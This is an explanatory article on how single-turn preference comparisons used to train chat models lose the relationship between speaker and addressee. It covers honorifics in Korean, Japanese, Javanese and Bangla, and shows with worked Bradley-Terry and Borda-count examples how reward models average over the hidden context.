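# Relationship and hierarchy context lost in single-turn AI response comparisons

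## What does a single-turn comparison leave out about who is speaking to whom?

AI chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude get much of their manner from human judgments. A model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing. Its developers then collect people's opinions of its replies and adjust it towards the replies people like. They often collect these opinions through comparisons, in which someone reads one request and two replies and picks the better one. Public rankings of AI models use the same sort of vote.

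Many of these comparisons are single-turn, meaning they consist of one message and the replies to it, with no earlier conversation. One message is enough when it contains everything a good answer depends on, as a sum or a chemistry question usually does, but it is often too little when the answer is something one person will say to another. Korean and Japanese speakers have to choose a verb ending that fits the listener's age, rank or closeness, and even without such endings, English speakers write differently to a boss than to a brother. In these cases, the better reply depends on who is speaking to whom, which the person comparing the replies often has to guess.

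### From a request to a trained model

Even a small comparison involves several people. The *asker* sent the request to the AI model. The *addressee* is the person who will receive the words, such as a boss who reads a message the model drafted. The *rater* chooses between the two replies and may know neither the asker nor the addressee. The *comparison item* is the request and its two replies.

Suppose the request is "Write a short message saying I cannot come on Saturday." One reply is deferential: "I am very sorry, but I will be unable to attend on Saturday. Please accept my apologies for the inconvenience." The other is familiar: "Can't make it Saturday, sorry! Next week instead?" Both fulfill the request. The deferential reply suits the head of a department but would puzzle an old friend, who might wonder what he had done wrong. The familiar reply suits the friend, though it might annoy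 the department head. The replies differ in *register*, the variety of a language that suits a kind of relationship or occasion, and nothing in the request settles which register is right.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the next steps in the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters rank the candidate replies by some criterion. If several raters judged the same replies, the developers combine their rankings, for instance by majority. They use the result to build a reward model, which can score any reply, and then tune the chat model to produce higher-scoring replies.

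A rater comparing replies to the Saturday message has to choose, so she pictures a situation, perhaps a shift she once had to miss, and picks the deferential draft. A typical dataset stores such a choice as a triplet of the context, the preferred reply and the rejected reply (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*). Here the context is only the sentence about Saturday, so the triplet doesn't include the boss she had in mind. If four more people judge the item and two of them picture a friend, a majority vote still selects the deferential draft, and the two dissenting votes are lost along with the reason for them.

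The reward model therefore trains on a request, two replies and a record of which reply the rater chose. The addressee is now hidden context, meaning a fact that affected the rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's training data. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the reward model and tune the chat model directly on the raters' choices. The addressee of the Saturday message is still missing, because these methods use the same triplets.

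The register can also be lost earlier, when developers generate the two replies. If both are deferential, choosing between them cannot teach the model anything about the familiar register. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports a related problem in attempts to steer two models towards particular cultural values, such as traditional or secular ones, by training on preferences between replies. When the candidates were independent samples, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about as often as chance. When the researchers prompted a model for deliberately varied candidates, the win rate rose to around 70–90%. The experiment concerned values and used an AI judge in place of human raters, so its numbers do not carry over to politeness, but the need for candidates that differ does.

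The bare format can still work well for some tasks. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) presents 6,858 comparisons from Arena, a site where people give a task to two unnamed models and vote. Each entry holds the person's prompt, the two finished websites, the models' working steps and the vote. For a browser game or a data dashboard, that is probably most of what matters. The paper also describes the common practice of having an AI model do the rating. The model gets the shared prompt and two outputs and has to predict which one a human user would prefer, so for a request like the Saturday message it has no more context than a human stranger does.

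### Four relationships in one short message

A single-turn comparison most obviously leaves out the relationship between the asker and the addressee, which includes at least power (how far one ranks above the other) and distance (how well they know each other). Knowing only that a message is going to a colleague is not enough to choose the right register, because a colleague of ten years and one who started on Monday may hold the same rank but expect different messages.

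The asker also has a relationship with the AI model. A reply to the Saturday request often contains a sentence to the asker ("Here is a message you could send") followed by the message itself, which is for someone else. In Korean, each part needs its own verb ending, and a good reply might well use a polite style with the asker and the intimate style of close friends in the draft. If the rater likes the draft but finds the opening sentence offhand, her one vote combines two judgments, one about each relationship, and nobody can separate them afterwards.

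A single-turn comparison can also leave out the speaker's relationship to any *referent*, a person the message mentions. (The speaker here is the asker, in whose name the message goes out, although an AI model wrote it.) Some languages use grammar to honour the person spoken about as well as the person spoken to. If the request continues "because Mr Kim is visiting", a Korean message can mark the verb "visit" for respect towards Mr Kim, even in a casual note to a friend. The right choice depends on whether Mr Kim is an important client, an uncle or a former classmate, and a rater who sees only the request cannot tell.

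The relationship between rater and asker is less visible because it lies outside the message. Sometimes they are the same person, who types a request, gets two drafts and picks one. She knows that "Saturday" in her request refers to her supervisor's retirement party, so her choice is sound, but the stored triplet still does not mention the supervisor. In other projects the rater is a stranger who has to guess what the asker meant. A student of 22 and a manager of 60 may well imagine different occasions for that Saturday. Having askers rate their own requests would remove the guesswork from the votes, but the reward model would still lack the context because it is trained only on what the dataset stores.

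### What the wording and earlier turns give away

A request usually contains some clue about who is speaking to whom. A title such as "Professor" may be enough to identify the relationship, and a word like "shift" or "rehearsal" narrows the possibilities. The language requested is also a clue, since someone who asks for a message in Hindi is probably writing to a Hindi speaker.

The politeness of a request is poor evidence of the asker's rank relative to the boss. A Korean asker might end the Saturday request with *sseo juseyo*, a polite "please write", or with the casual *sseo jwo*, but that ending marks the asker's stance towards the AI model. Plenty of people could be courteous to a chatbot and blunt with their friends, or curt with the chatbot and careful with the boss. "I cannot go" might be *mot gamnida* to a boss and *mot ga* to a friend, but inside the request it becomes reported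 speech, *mot gandago*. Korean reported speech normally uses one plain form whoever the eventual listener is, so this phrase doesn't show the register of the message.

A longer conversation helps only if the relationship comes up in it. A follow-up such as "a bit shorter, please" adds no information about the addressee, while "it's for my supervisor" does. In each test, *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how AI models use remembered preferences, pairs two situations that lead to the same request. A stored preference fits one situation, and the model ought to set it aside in the other. The main score, selectivity, is the rate at which the model uses the preference where it fits minus the rate at which it uses it where it does not, so a model that always or never applies the preference scores zero. PairPref does not test rank or kinship as such, but a parallel case would be a stored preference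 for formal wording, which would help with the department head and spoil the note to the friend. A model can do well on such a pair because the earlier conversation describes the situation, however many turns it has.

### What real datasets record

PRISM and CARE are preference datasets designed to capture cultural differences, so they are a reasonable place to look for information about the asker's role.

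*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes 8,011 conversations that 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, held with 21 AI models in late 2023. Participants scored the replies to their own messages from 1 to 100, so anyone who asked for a Saturday message would have known whom it was for when scoring the replies.

The dataset records each participant's age, gender, education, employment status, marital status, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency, countries of birth and residence, a short self-description, and opinions on how AI models should behave. For each reply, it records the participant's message, the model's text and the score. None of these fields records the participant's role in the exchange or relationship to an addressee. The employment field can show that a participant works full-time, but not that she is asking for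 help with a message to her manager.

Kirk and colleagues linked ratings to profiles because pooled anonymous ratings hide real disagreement between people. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, point out that the same PRISM reply can score 85 from one user and 40 from another. A profile can help explain such a gap, but not why one woman wants a deferential draft for her manager at noon and a familiar one for her sister an hour later, because her profile is identical both times. More demographic detail would not capture the relationship, which varies between messages from the same person.

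The relationship can still appear in what participants typed. In one of PRISM's three conversation types, they were invited to raise something important to them, with work, family and relationships among the suggestions, and they wrote free-text feedback at the end of each conversation. But their messages averaged only about 70 characters (the Saturday request has 55), so they had little room for background. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns. In the first turn, the replies came from up to four different models. After that, both replies came from the participant's favourite model, and Kirk and colleagues found these more alike in style and content. So if the asker mentions her manager only in her second message, the two drafts she then sees are less likely to differ in register.

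*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) examines cultural knowledge through 3,490 questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. Native speakers ranked replies from nine AI models by cultural appropriateness and scored them from 1 to 10. Many of the questions came from existing collections, so the rater was often judging an answer to a stranger's question. Each question is labeled with a category, an associated culture and a geographic scope, which can be narrower than a nation or as wide as the world. The paper describes no label for the asker's role, and it describes the raters only as native speakers who know the culture in question, whereas PRISM includes a detailed profile of each rater.

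CARE does include hierarchy as a topic. Of its questions, 457 concern social norms, and some ask how to address a boss or whether one may call elders by their first names. These questions specify the relationship, so a rater can answer them without knowing who is asking. The Saturday request is made within a relationship that it doesn't specify. The close agreement between CARE's raters, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 to 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement), is therefore limited evidence that raters would agree on such requests. Native speakers can agree that one does not pass food from chopsticks to chopsticks in Japan and still disagree about the Saturday message because they imagine different readers.

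The dataset that accompanies *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, called Community Alignment, is much larger, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in five countries. About two thirds are in Italian, French, Portuguese or Hindi rather than English, and all four languages have more than one word for "you" depending on the relationship. Raters wrote some of the opening requests themselves, so they knew the relationship behind those, but they had to guess it for requests that the researchers supplied. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 of the requests, which shows where raters disagreed but not why. For 44% of the comparisons, however, raters also explained why they preferred the reply they chose. If a rater writes that nobody would send such a thing to a boss, the explanation records who the addressee is, but this helps only training methods that use the explanations.

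## How do rank, age and kinship decide what is appropriate?

If the rater learns that the Saturday message is for a boss, the response she should prefer depends on the language. In English she might look for an apology and a calmer tone. In Korean she also has to check the verb endings, and in Javanese a message to a boss needs different words, even for ordinary things like eating.

English writers can often leave out words that would show their relationship to the person they are addressing. Korean and Japanese speakers are less able to do this, because even "it is raining" has one version for friends and another for strangers.

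### Words and endings that depend on rank

Javanese has more than 98 million speakers and four main speech levels. *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?* (Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues, 2025) gives example sentences in all four. One is about a woman named Srini who ate vegetables in peanut sauce from a folded banana leaf.

| Level | Sentence | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
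| Ngoko | Mbak Srini *mangan* pecel *ajange* pincuk. | Between equals, or to someone of lower status |
| Ngoko Alus | Mbak Srini *dhahar* pecel *ambenge* pincuk. | To someone of slightly higher status, while staying informal |
| Krama | Mbak Srini *nedha* pecel *ajangipun* pincuk. | To someone of higher status, or someone unfamiliar |
| Krama Alus | Mbak Srini *dhahar* pecel *ambengipun* pincuk. | To someone of much higher status, or on very formal occasions |

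The ending on the word for the plate depends on the listener. It is *-e* in the two Ngoko levels and *-ipun* in the two Krama levels. The verb depends on Srini, because *dhahar* honours the person who is eating, while *mangan* and *nedha* do not. A speaker can therefore use Ngoko Alus to honour Srini in an otherwise familiar sentence, or Krama to be formal with the listener without honouring Srini. If the listener is also the one eating, both kinds of respect go to the same person and the four levels look like a single scale of respect.

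*Building Korean Linguistic Resource for NLU Data Generation* (Yoon, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) lists six styles of Korean verb ending for addressing a listener, two of which are falling out of use. In one example, a speaker asks to create a bank account (*gyejwa gaeseol*). Ending the request with *haejusipsio* is formal and raises the listener. *Haejwoyo* is polite but less formal, *haejwo* suits a close friend, and *haejwora* puts the listener below the speaker, as when an adult talks to a child. All four versions ask for the same account, so a rater who checks only whether the sentence makes the right request has no reason to prefer one.

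Japanese speakers can also honour a person they are talking about, and how they do so depends on that person's role in the sentence. Sekizawa and Yanaka (2023), in *Analyzing Syntactic Generalization Capacity of Pre-trained Language Models on Japanese Honorific Conversion*, illustrate this with a teacher, *sensei*. In *sensei ga Hanako o homete irasshatta*, "the teacher praised Hanako", the teacher acts, and the subject honorific *irasshatta* raises the teacher's action. In *sensei no tokoro ni ukagau*, "I will visit the teacher", the speaker acts and uses the humble verb *ukagau* in place of the ordinary *tazuneru*. This object honorific honours the teacher by lowering the speaker's action. Both sentences end in a plain form, so a student could say either to a classmate. To another teacher, the student would use *irasshaimashita* and *ukagaimasu*, which add politeness towards the listener.

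Sometimes the words alone do not identify the person honoured. In another of Sekizawa and Yanaka's examples, a boss asks whether any snacks are left, and a junior worker answers *nokori wa itadakimashita*, "had the rest", with a humble verb. The junior is deferring to whoever provided the snacks, who may be the boss or some other senior person. The answer also has no subject, so either "I" or "we" may have eaten them. Everyone in the office would know who provided the snacks and who ate them, but a rater could not tell from these two lines alone.

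### Age and family

Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh, has three words for "you". In *BANGLASOCIALBENCH*, Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026) explain that speakers typically use *apni* for elders, people in authority and strangers. They use *tumi* for peers, or for someone lower whom they want to treat politely, and *tui* for close friends, siblings and children. So *tui* can address an equal, such as a best friend, or someone lower, such as a small child, but it would offend a stranger.

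Kinship terms add further distinctions. An English speaker can say "uncle", but a Bangla speaker has to specify whether he is a father's brother (*chacha*) or a mother's brother (*mama*). The word can also depend on religion, since Bengali Hindus generally say *kaka* where Bengali Muslims say *chacha*. Hindi speakers also distinguish the father's brothers by age, calling his older brother *tau* and his younger brother *chacha*. If the Saturday request said "I cannot come because my uncle is visiting", it would not include the information an AI model needs to write the message in Hindi, which is the side of the family the uncle belongs to and, if he is the father's brother, whether he is older or younger than the father.

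People also use these words for those who are not relatives. Sijan and colleagues note that Bangla speakers use them for people in their social circle, and the term they choose shows the other person's age, gender and standing. A Hindi speaker can call a shopkeeper *bhaiya*, "elder brother", or *chacha*, "uncle", if he is a good deal older. The choice depends on the ages of both people, so one customer may call him brother and another may call him uncle. In the Javanese sentence, the *Mbak* before Srini's name is another such word and literally means "elder sister".

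### The direction of the message and the person listening

The appropriate form can depend on which person in a relationship is speaking. Farhansyah and colleagues expect a Javanese student to speak to a teacher in Krama Alus, while the teacher may answer in Ngoko. An older Bangladeshi may say *tumi* to a younger colleague who says *apni* in return. An item that describes "a message between a student and a teacher" is therefore incomplete, because a draft that suits the student would sound strange coming from the teacher. Other relationships are symmetrical, such as that between two adult strangers in Dhaka, who would normally both say *apni*.

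The form can also change with the listener, even when the speaker and the person spoken about stay the same. Haugh (2005), in *The importance of "place" in Japanese politeness*, describes a secretary who takes a call for his boss from outside the company. He will often use humble forms about the boss, who outranks him, because he and the boss belong to the same group in relation to the caller. Similarly, a student may drop the polite suffix *-san* from a close friend's name when talking to her, but has to put it back when mentioning her to the friend's parents. The friend then counts as a member of their family, to which the student does not belong.

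Pizziconi's *Introduction* (2013) to a journal issue on Japanese contrasts how Japanese and Korean speakers refer to their own parents. Speakers of standard Japanese avoid deferential terms for their parents when they talk to outsiders. Korean speakers do use the honorific verb marker for their parents, and studies have found them more likely to use it with outsiders than inside the family. Two comparison items could therefore describe the same roles, such as a daughter telling her manager about her father, but need opposite answers in Japanese and Korean.

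### When the relationship changes what is said

Sometimes a message is inappropriate however it is worded. Pizziconi's *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language* compares two offers that a student might make to a teacher, both using the humble form of "write". "Shall I write down everyone's email address for you?" is fine, but "Shall I write an essay for you?" sounds odd, because the humble form presents the action as a benefit to the teacher, and students normally write essays for themselves. A more respectful ending would not help, because the problem is the offer itself. Honorifics can also clash with the content. A Japanese speaker can say that his teacher killed a classmate, but using the honorific form of "kill" makes the sentence bizarre.

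In Persian *taarof*, people may even say no when they mean yes. Sijan and colleagues mention it as a system of ritual politeness with indirect offers and refusals. A host offers tea, and the guest, who would like some, declines at first to avoid seeming greedy. The host offers again, perhaps more than once, to show that the offer is sincere, and the guest accepts. A taxi driver may likewise tell a passenger that the fare is nothing, *ghabel nadare*, but still expect the money.

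Refusing can also be rude. If a hostess at a family dinner has pressed a dish on a guest several times and finally put some on his plate, it is rude for him to keep refusing, because she may conclude that he dislikes her cooking or doubts her sincerity. Close friends may skip the ritual of offering and refusing, and a friend who insisted on it could seem cold.

A user asks, "My neighbour has offered me tea. What should I say?" One reply accepts warmly and the other declines with thanks. A rater who does not know *taarof* would probably find the acceptance more natural. A rater from Tehran might prefer the refusal if this is an older neighbour's first offer, and the acceptance if it is the third. To choose, she would need to know both the roles and how many times the neighbour had offered.

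### Do speakers calculate politeness or observe their place?

Linguists disagree about why people make these adjustments, and their disagreement bears on how much a description of the roles can settle. The best-known theory is that of Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who published *Politeness* in 1987. It starts from *face*, the public self-image that people want to protect. As Pizziconi summarises the theory, face has a negative side, the wish to act freely and without imposition, and a positive side, the wish for approval. A request threatens the listener's negative face because it intrudes on his freedom, and a criticism threatens his positive face. A speaker can make the threat openly, soften it to some degree or avoid it by keeping quiet. Brown and Levinson think that she chooses among these strategies according to the weight of the threat:

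W = D + P + R

W is the weight of the threat, D is the social distance between speaker and listener, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how large an imposition the act is in that culture. The speaker does more to soften a heavier threat.

As an illustration, we can score each quantity from 1 to 5 for requests made in a university department. When the head of department asks a junior lecturer for a timetable, P is 1, D is 2 and R is 1, for a total of 4. "Could you send me the timetable?" is probably enough. When the lecturer asks the head for it, P rises to 4 and the total to 7, so he might write "I was wondering whether you might have a copy of the timetable." If he asks a close friend to lend him a month's rent, P and D are both 1 but R is 5, so the total is again 7. The formula therefore predicts about as much care with the friend as with the head. This makes careful wording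 weak evidence of rank, since the writer may simply be asking for a lot.

Two Japanese linguists, Yoshiko Matsumoto and Sachiko Ide, objected that much of Japanese politeness does not soften anything. In Matsumoto's simplest example, "Today is Saturday" can be *kyoo wa doyoobi da* to a friend, *kyoo wa doyoobi desu* in ordinary polite speech, or *kyoo wa doyoobi degozaimasu* on a very formal occasion. The speaker has to choose one of these forms even though she is not asking for anything or criticising anyone.

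Defenders of Brown and Levinson's formula replied that the listener's power over the speaker (P) is larger when the listener is a superior, so the weight of the threat (W) rises whatever the speaker says. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if the remark threatens the listener in the first place. Pizziconi, who defends much of the theory, points out that it does not explain why telling someone the day of the week should count as a threat.

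Matsumoto concluded that these forms mainly acknowledge the listener's position relative to the speaker. She also cited the greeting *doozo yoroshiku onegai shimasu*, roughly "please treat me favourably", which people say when they are introduced. She noted that it is polite even though it imposes on the listener. This argument is weaker than the one about Saturday. Pizziconi replies that speakers normally reserve the greeting's humble construction for acts that benefit the listener, and that the phrase works as a ritual compliment to someone with the power to grant favours. If so, the greeting appeals to positive face and fits a modified version of Brown and Levinson's theory.

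Ide calls observing one's place *wakimae*, which linguists usually translate as "discernment". The speaker recognises the ranks and roles of everyone involved, including people she only mentions, and uses the form that convention assigns to them. Ide contrasted this with *volition*, where a speaker chooses to joke, hint or seek agreement to get a message across. She compared the choice of honorifics to grammatical agreement, which leaves the speaker little to decide. In *Roots of the wakimae aspect of linguistic politeness*, she later traced discernment partly to a Japanese sense of self that separates an in-group from an out-group. Speakers have to use honorifics towards listeners in the out-group, whether or not they want anything from those listeners.

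Pizziconi's *Honorifics* describes a survey in which Ide and her colleagues gave Japanese and American respondents about twenty ways of asking to borrow a pen and about twenty kinds of people to ask, such as a professor or a department store clerk. The Japanese answers fell into two clusters, one for intimates and one for everybody else. The Americans used the same forms with a wider range of people. These results suggest that roles narrow the choice more in Japanese, but the respondents were reporting what they would say, and people tend to follow a rule more neatly when they describe their speech than when they talk. Every request was also for a pen, so the survey could not show how the choice changes when the favour is bigger.

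### Speakers who change forms for effect

Japanese speakers often switch between polite and plain forms with the same listener, so rank alone does not determine which they use. Pizziconi discusses an interview between two old friends. The interviewer spoke formally because the interview was public. Then, although neither person's rank had changed, she criticised her friend and dropped the polite forms in the same remark. Pizziconi takes the plain form as a reminder of their friendship that made the criticism easier to accept, rather than as further rudeness.

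According to Dunn, Shigeko Okamoto suggests in *Situated politeness* that speakers mix honorific and plain forms to reach a suitable level of deference, much as one might mix hot and cold water. Dunn adds that speakers are not always consistent, even when talking about the same person in the same situation. In *The use and interpretation of addressee honorifics and plain forms in Japanese*, Okamoto (2011) treats both forms as ways people build relationships, identities and settings, and finds that their meanings can be ambiguous.

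Pizziconi gives an example of a Japanese sentence whose meaning depends on who is speaking to whom. *Ashita made ni todokete itadakemasu ka*, "Could you kindly deliver it by tomorrow?", has a humble verb and a polite ending. Overheard without context, it sounds like an employee asking a superior or a colleague she does not know well. If a mother says it to her small daughter, they are probably playing at offices. If a wife says it to her husband, with whom she is normally informal, the politeness may be cold, and she may be asking for the divorce papers. A rater who knew only that the couple were married would reject the sentence as much too formal, even though the wife might have intended that formality.

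Pizziconi also doubts that discernment sets Japanese apart from English. In her example, a head of department asks a junior lecturer for a timetable. "Send me the timetable" could sound bossy, "Could you send me the timetable?" would be acceptable, and "I don't suppose you'd be so kind as to send me the timetable" would sound sarcastic. An English speaker has to recognise the ranks to notice these differences. Rank alone is not enough, because the blunt version becomes more acceptable if the head has asked before.

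Ide's later work, as Pizziconi reports, allows speakers some choice, but only within limits that the situation sets. A study by Naomi Geyer in the same journal issue supports Ide on this point. Geyer found that speakers who were teasing in a relaxed style went back to honorifics when they spoke directly to a superior. Haugh takes a position between the two camps. He agrees with Ide that Japanese politeness is largely about acknowledging a person's place, but he thinks real usage varies too much for fixed norms to control it.

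Pizziconi argues that honorifics are most predictable when differences in power or distance are large, and that they vary more in between. She cites a similar finding by Nessa Wolfson about invitations and compliments. People treated intimates, strangers and those of clearly different status in much the same way, but behaved differently with acquaintances, co-workers and friends who were not close. People are less certain where they stand in those middle relationships, so they have more to work out as they talk.

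### What this means for a comparison item

If Ide and Matsumoto are right, an item usually needs to state only who is speaking, to whom and about whom, and in what setting. A Korean employee's request to a department head she barely knows should not end in the casual *haejwo*, and a rater can reject such a draft knowing only the two roles. On Brown and Levinson's account, the item should also show how serious the request or offence is. An apology that suits missing the boss's wedding would be excessive for missing her barbecue.

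If Pizziconi and Okamoto are right, some items will have several good answers even then. Suppose two Japanese colleagues have worked together for a year and one is three years older. The younger one could write her Saturday message in polite forms, which would keep the relationship as it is, or mix in some plain forms, which might suggest that they are becoming friends. Both drafts could be good, and which is better depends on what she wants. The item could add that she wants a friendlier relationship, but then it would state an intention as well as a relationship. Sijan and colleagues let their annotators name a second acceptable pronoun for such cases.

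Personal convictions can also affect word choice. A Japanese man who mentions his wife to a colleague has several words to choose from. The traditional one is *kanai*, literally "inside the home", and some people avoid it for that reason. Some men who believe in equality instead say *okusan*, which by convention refers to other men's wives and sounds more respectful. Pizziconi reports that women's groups have protested against *okusan* too, because it also places the wife inside the house. A rater who is told only that a husband is speaking to a colleague therefore can't know which word this husband would use.

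Two Japanese raters may both know that a draft is addressed to a slightly older colleague and still disagree about it. In a 2007 survey of 1,975 people by Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, which Pizziconi cites, 71% found other people's way of speaking questionable. About 80% thought the language was in disarray, and two thirds of those blamed honorifics above all. A quarter of respondents lacked confidence in their own use of honorifics. These figures measure complaints and worries rather than mistakes, but they make it unlikely that every Japanese rater has the same rule in mind.

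## What does a reward model learn when the relationship is hidden?

An AI model that drafts "Are you coming on Saturday?" in Bangla has to choose among the respectful *apni*, the ordinary *tumi* and the intimate *tui*. If the request does not say who the message is for, some raters will picture an uncle and others a classmate, and they will vote for different drafts. The reward model still gives each draft a single score. Because a known formula links the votes to the scores, we can work out which pronoun scores highest and whether it is a good choice.

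### From votes to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each reply has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here exp(r) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. A reply's chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two scores. Replies with equal scores should each win half the time. A reply that leads by 1 point should win 73% of the time, and one that leads by 2 points should win 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

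The formula treats disagreement as random error around one shared scale. If 60% of raters prefer the *tumi* draft to the *apni* draft, the best fit for that pair alone scores the *tumi* draft about 0.4 higher. The difference is the same whether every rater found the choice difficult or 60% pictured a classmate and 40% an uncle.

### Why the scores follow Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when votes depend on hidden context, the fitted reward model ranks replies by a voting rule called Borda count. A reply's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other replies.

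The theorem assumes a finite set of replies, an unlimited number of comparisons, raters who compare every pair equally often, and a model that can give each reply any score. A small penalty on large scores guarantees that a best fit exists. Without it, the score of a reply that always wins would grow without limit.

Leaving the penalty aside, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Each pair of replies has a win share, such as 60% for *tumi* against *apni*.
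2. Training raises a reply's score if the formula predicts too few wins for it, and lowers the score if the formula predicts too many. It settles when the reply's predicted win shares, added up over all its opponents, equal its actual ones.
3. A reply with a higher actual total therefore needs a higher predicted total.
4. Raising a reply's score raises its predicted chance against every opponent, so the reply with the higher total must have the higher score.

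The equality in step 2 is much older than chat models. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, it already appears in the work of Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. Methods that skip the reward model, such as DPO, do not avoid the result. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) uses Borda count to predict how DPO ranks replies.

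Real training breaks some of the theorem's conditions. A reward model scores millions of replies with the same parameters, so it cannot set each score independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can rank a reply below one that every rater likes less. The theorem is best read as describing what the method does when everything else goes well.

### Three pronouns and an unknown addressee

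Suppose raters compare three drafts of the Saturday question that differ only in the pronoun and its verb ending. They all agree about Bangla manners but picture different people. The shares here are invented.

| Imagined addressee | Share of raters | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elder | 40% | *apni* | *tumi* | *tui* |
| Peer | 35% | *tumi* | *tui* | *apni* |
| Close younger person | 25% | *tui* | *tumi* | *apni* |

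The 60% of raters who picture a peer or a younger person prefer *tumi* to *apni*, and the 75% who picture an elder or a peer prefer *tumi* to *tui*. The win shares for *tumi* add up to 1.35, compared with 0.85 for *tui* (60% against *apni* and 25% against *tumi*) and 0.80 for *apni* (40% against each of the others).

*Tumi* therefore gets the highest score, although it is the best pronoun for only 35% of the imagined addressees and *apni* is best for 40%. It wins because it is nobody's last choice. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count favors broad acceptability over strong support from a smaller group. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, suggest that this may be one reason some chat models seem to give safe, average answers.

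If we set the score of *apni* to 0, the best fit gives *tui* 0.07 and *tumi* 0.77. The next stage of training can magnify these gaps. In the standard setup, ideal training multiplies the chat model's original probability of writing a reply by exp(βr), where r is the reply's score and β sets how strongly training follows it. If the model first used the three pronouns equally often, a β of 1 would raise *tumi* to about 51% of messages. A β of 5 would raise it to 95%, so without information about the addressee, the model would almost always use the pronoun for peers.

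The result also depends on whom the raters picture. If 70% picture an elder, 20% a peer and 10% a younger person, *apni* scores highest at 1.40, compared with 1.20 for *tumi* and 0.40 for *tui*. A team of students might mostly picture classmates, while a team of older office workers pictures superiors. The two teams could train quite different models from the same requests, even if they agreed on how to address any given person. Both teams might also picture different people from the ones users actually write to.

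Adding a draft that nobody would send can change the winner. If 65% of raters picture an elder and 35% picture a peer, *apni* beats *tumi* by 65% to 35% when those are the only two drafts. A *tui* draft is not the best choice for either addressee, but adding it puts *tumi* first when each draft's win rates are summed. *Apni* gets 65% against each of the other two, for a total of 1.30, while *tumi* gets 35% against *apni* and 100% against *tui*, for a total of 1.35.

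Near-copies can distort the order too. In the original example, *tui* was slightly ahead of *apni*. Adding a second, trivially reworded *tumi* draft would put *apni* ahead by 1.20 to 1.10, because *apni* does better against *tumi* than *tui* does. The developers who generate the drafts can therefore influence the scores without changing anyone's opinion.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. This replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which, as Halpern and colleagues explain, counts how many head-to-head contests a reply wins. The change would restore *apni* to first place in the example with 65% elders, but in the original example *tumi* wins both its contests and stays first.

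### The cost of a wrong pronoun

Borda count also doesn't account for how bad each mistake is. Calling a classmate *apni* may sound stiff, but calling his grandfather *tui* is an insult. We can assign each mistake a made-up penalty and average the penalties over the original shares.

| Pronoun | Elder (40%) | Peer (35%) | Younger (25%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *apni* | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.20 |
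| *tumi* | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.85 |
| *tui* | 10 | 1 | 0 | 4.35 |

*Apni*, which came last by Borda count, is now the best choice. It is the wrong form for 60% of addressees, but the error is never serious. A formal default can therefore be reasonable when the relationship is unknown. Over-politeness is clearer evidence of a fault once someone has stated the relationship.

The votes cannot show how large these penalties are. Suppose elders were more relaxed, so that the penalty with them was 1 for *tumi* and 2 for *tui*. Every rater would still rank the drafts in the same order and cast the same votes. But the expected penalties would be 1.20 for *apni*, 0.65 for *tumi* and 1.15 for *tui*, so *tumi* would be the right default after all. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when some context is hidden, no method can always recover which reply has the highest average value, even with unlimited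 comparisons.

They also identify an exception: if the hidden context adds the same kind of random, independent variation to every reply, the Bradley-Terry scores normally still rank the replies by their average value. A rater's lapses of attention might have roughly that effect, but a hidden addressee does not, because *apni* becomes better and *tui* worse when the addressee is an elder.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives a more extreme example. Ninety percent of people value one reply at 1 and the alternative at 0.5, but the other 10% find the first reply offensive and value it at −10. The first reply's average value is −0.1, below the alternative's 0.5, yet it has the higher Borda count and DPO favours it. If the hidden difference between people is their relationship to the speaker, the offended 10% could be the grandparents.

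Asking for ratings instead of choices is one way to recover how much better or worse one reply is than another. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to numerical scores by least squares recovers the average value of each reply, even with hidden context. PRISM and CARE both collected scores, so they may hold information that choices alone would lack. Ratings help only if raters use the scale in similar ways, and the average still depends on whom the raters pictured.

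Another way is to ask the same person to judge the same pair repeatedly. If she wavers, her preference is probably weak. Aiyer and Shao (2026) prove in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that the number of repeats needed for each user and task grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average value between the options. But they assume that a person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a known level of randomness. If a gap of 4 or 10 in our costs meant the same gap in scores, a rater picturing an elder would reject *tumi* about 98% of the time and *tui* about 99.995% of the time. Telling these rates apart would take an impractical number of repeats, so it would be easier to ask her how rude each draft is.

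Response time may be an easier clue to collect. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) builds on a psychological model in which people decide faster when the difference between two options is larger. A rater who instantly rejects *tui* may therefore have a stronger preference than one who hesitates.

### Why pooled votes cannot separate addressees from tastes

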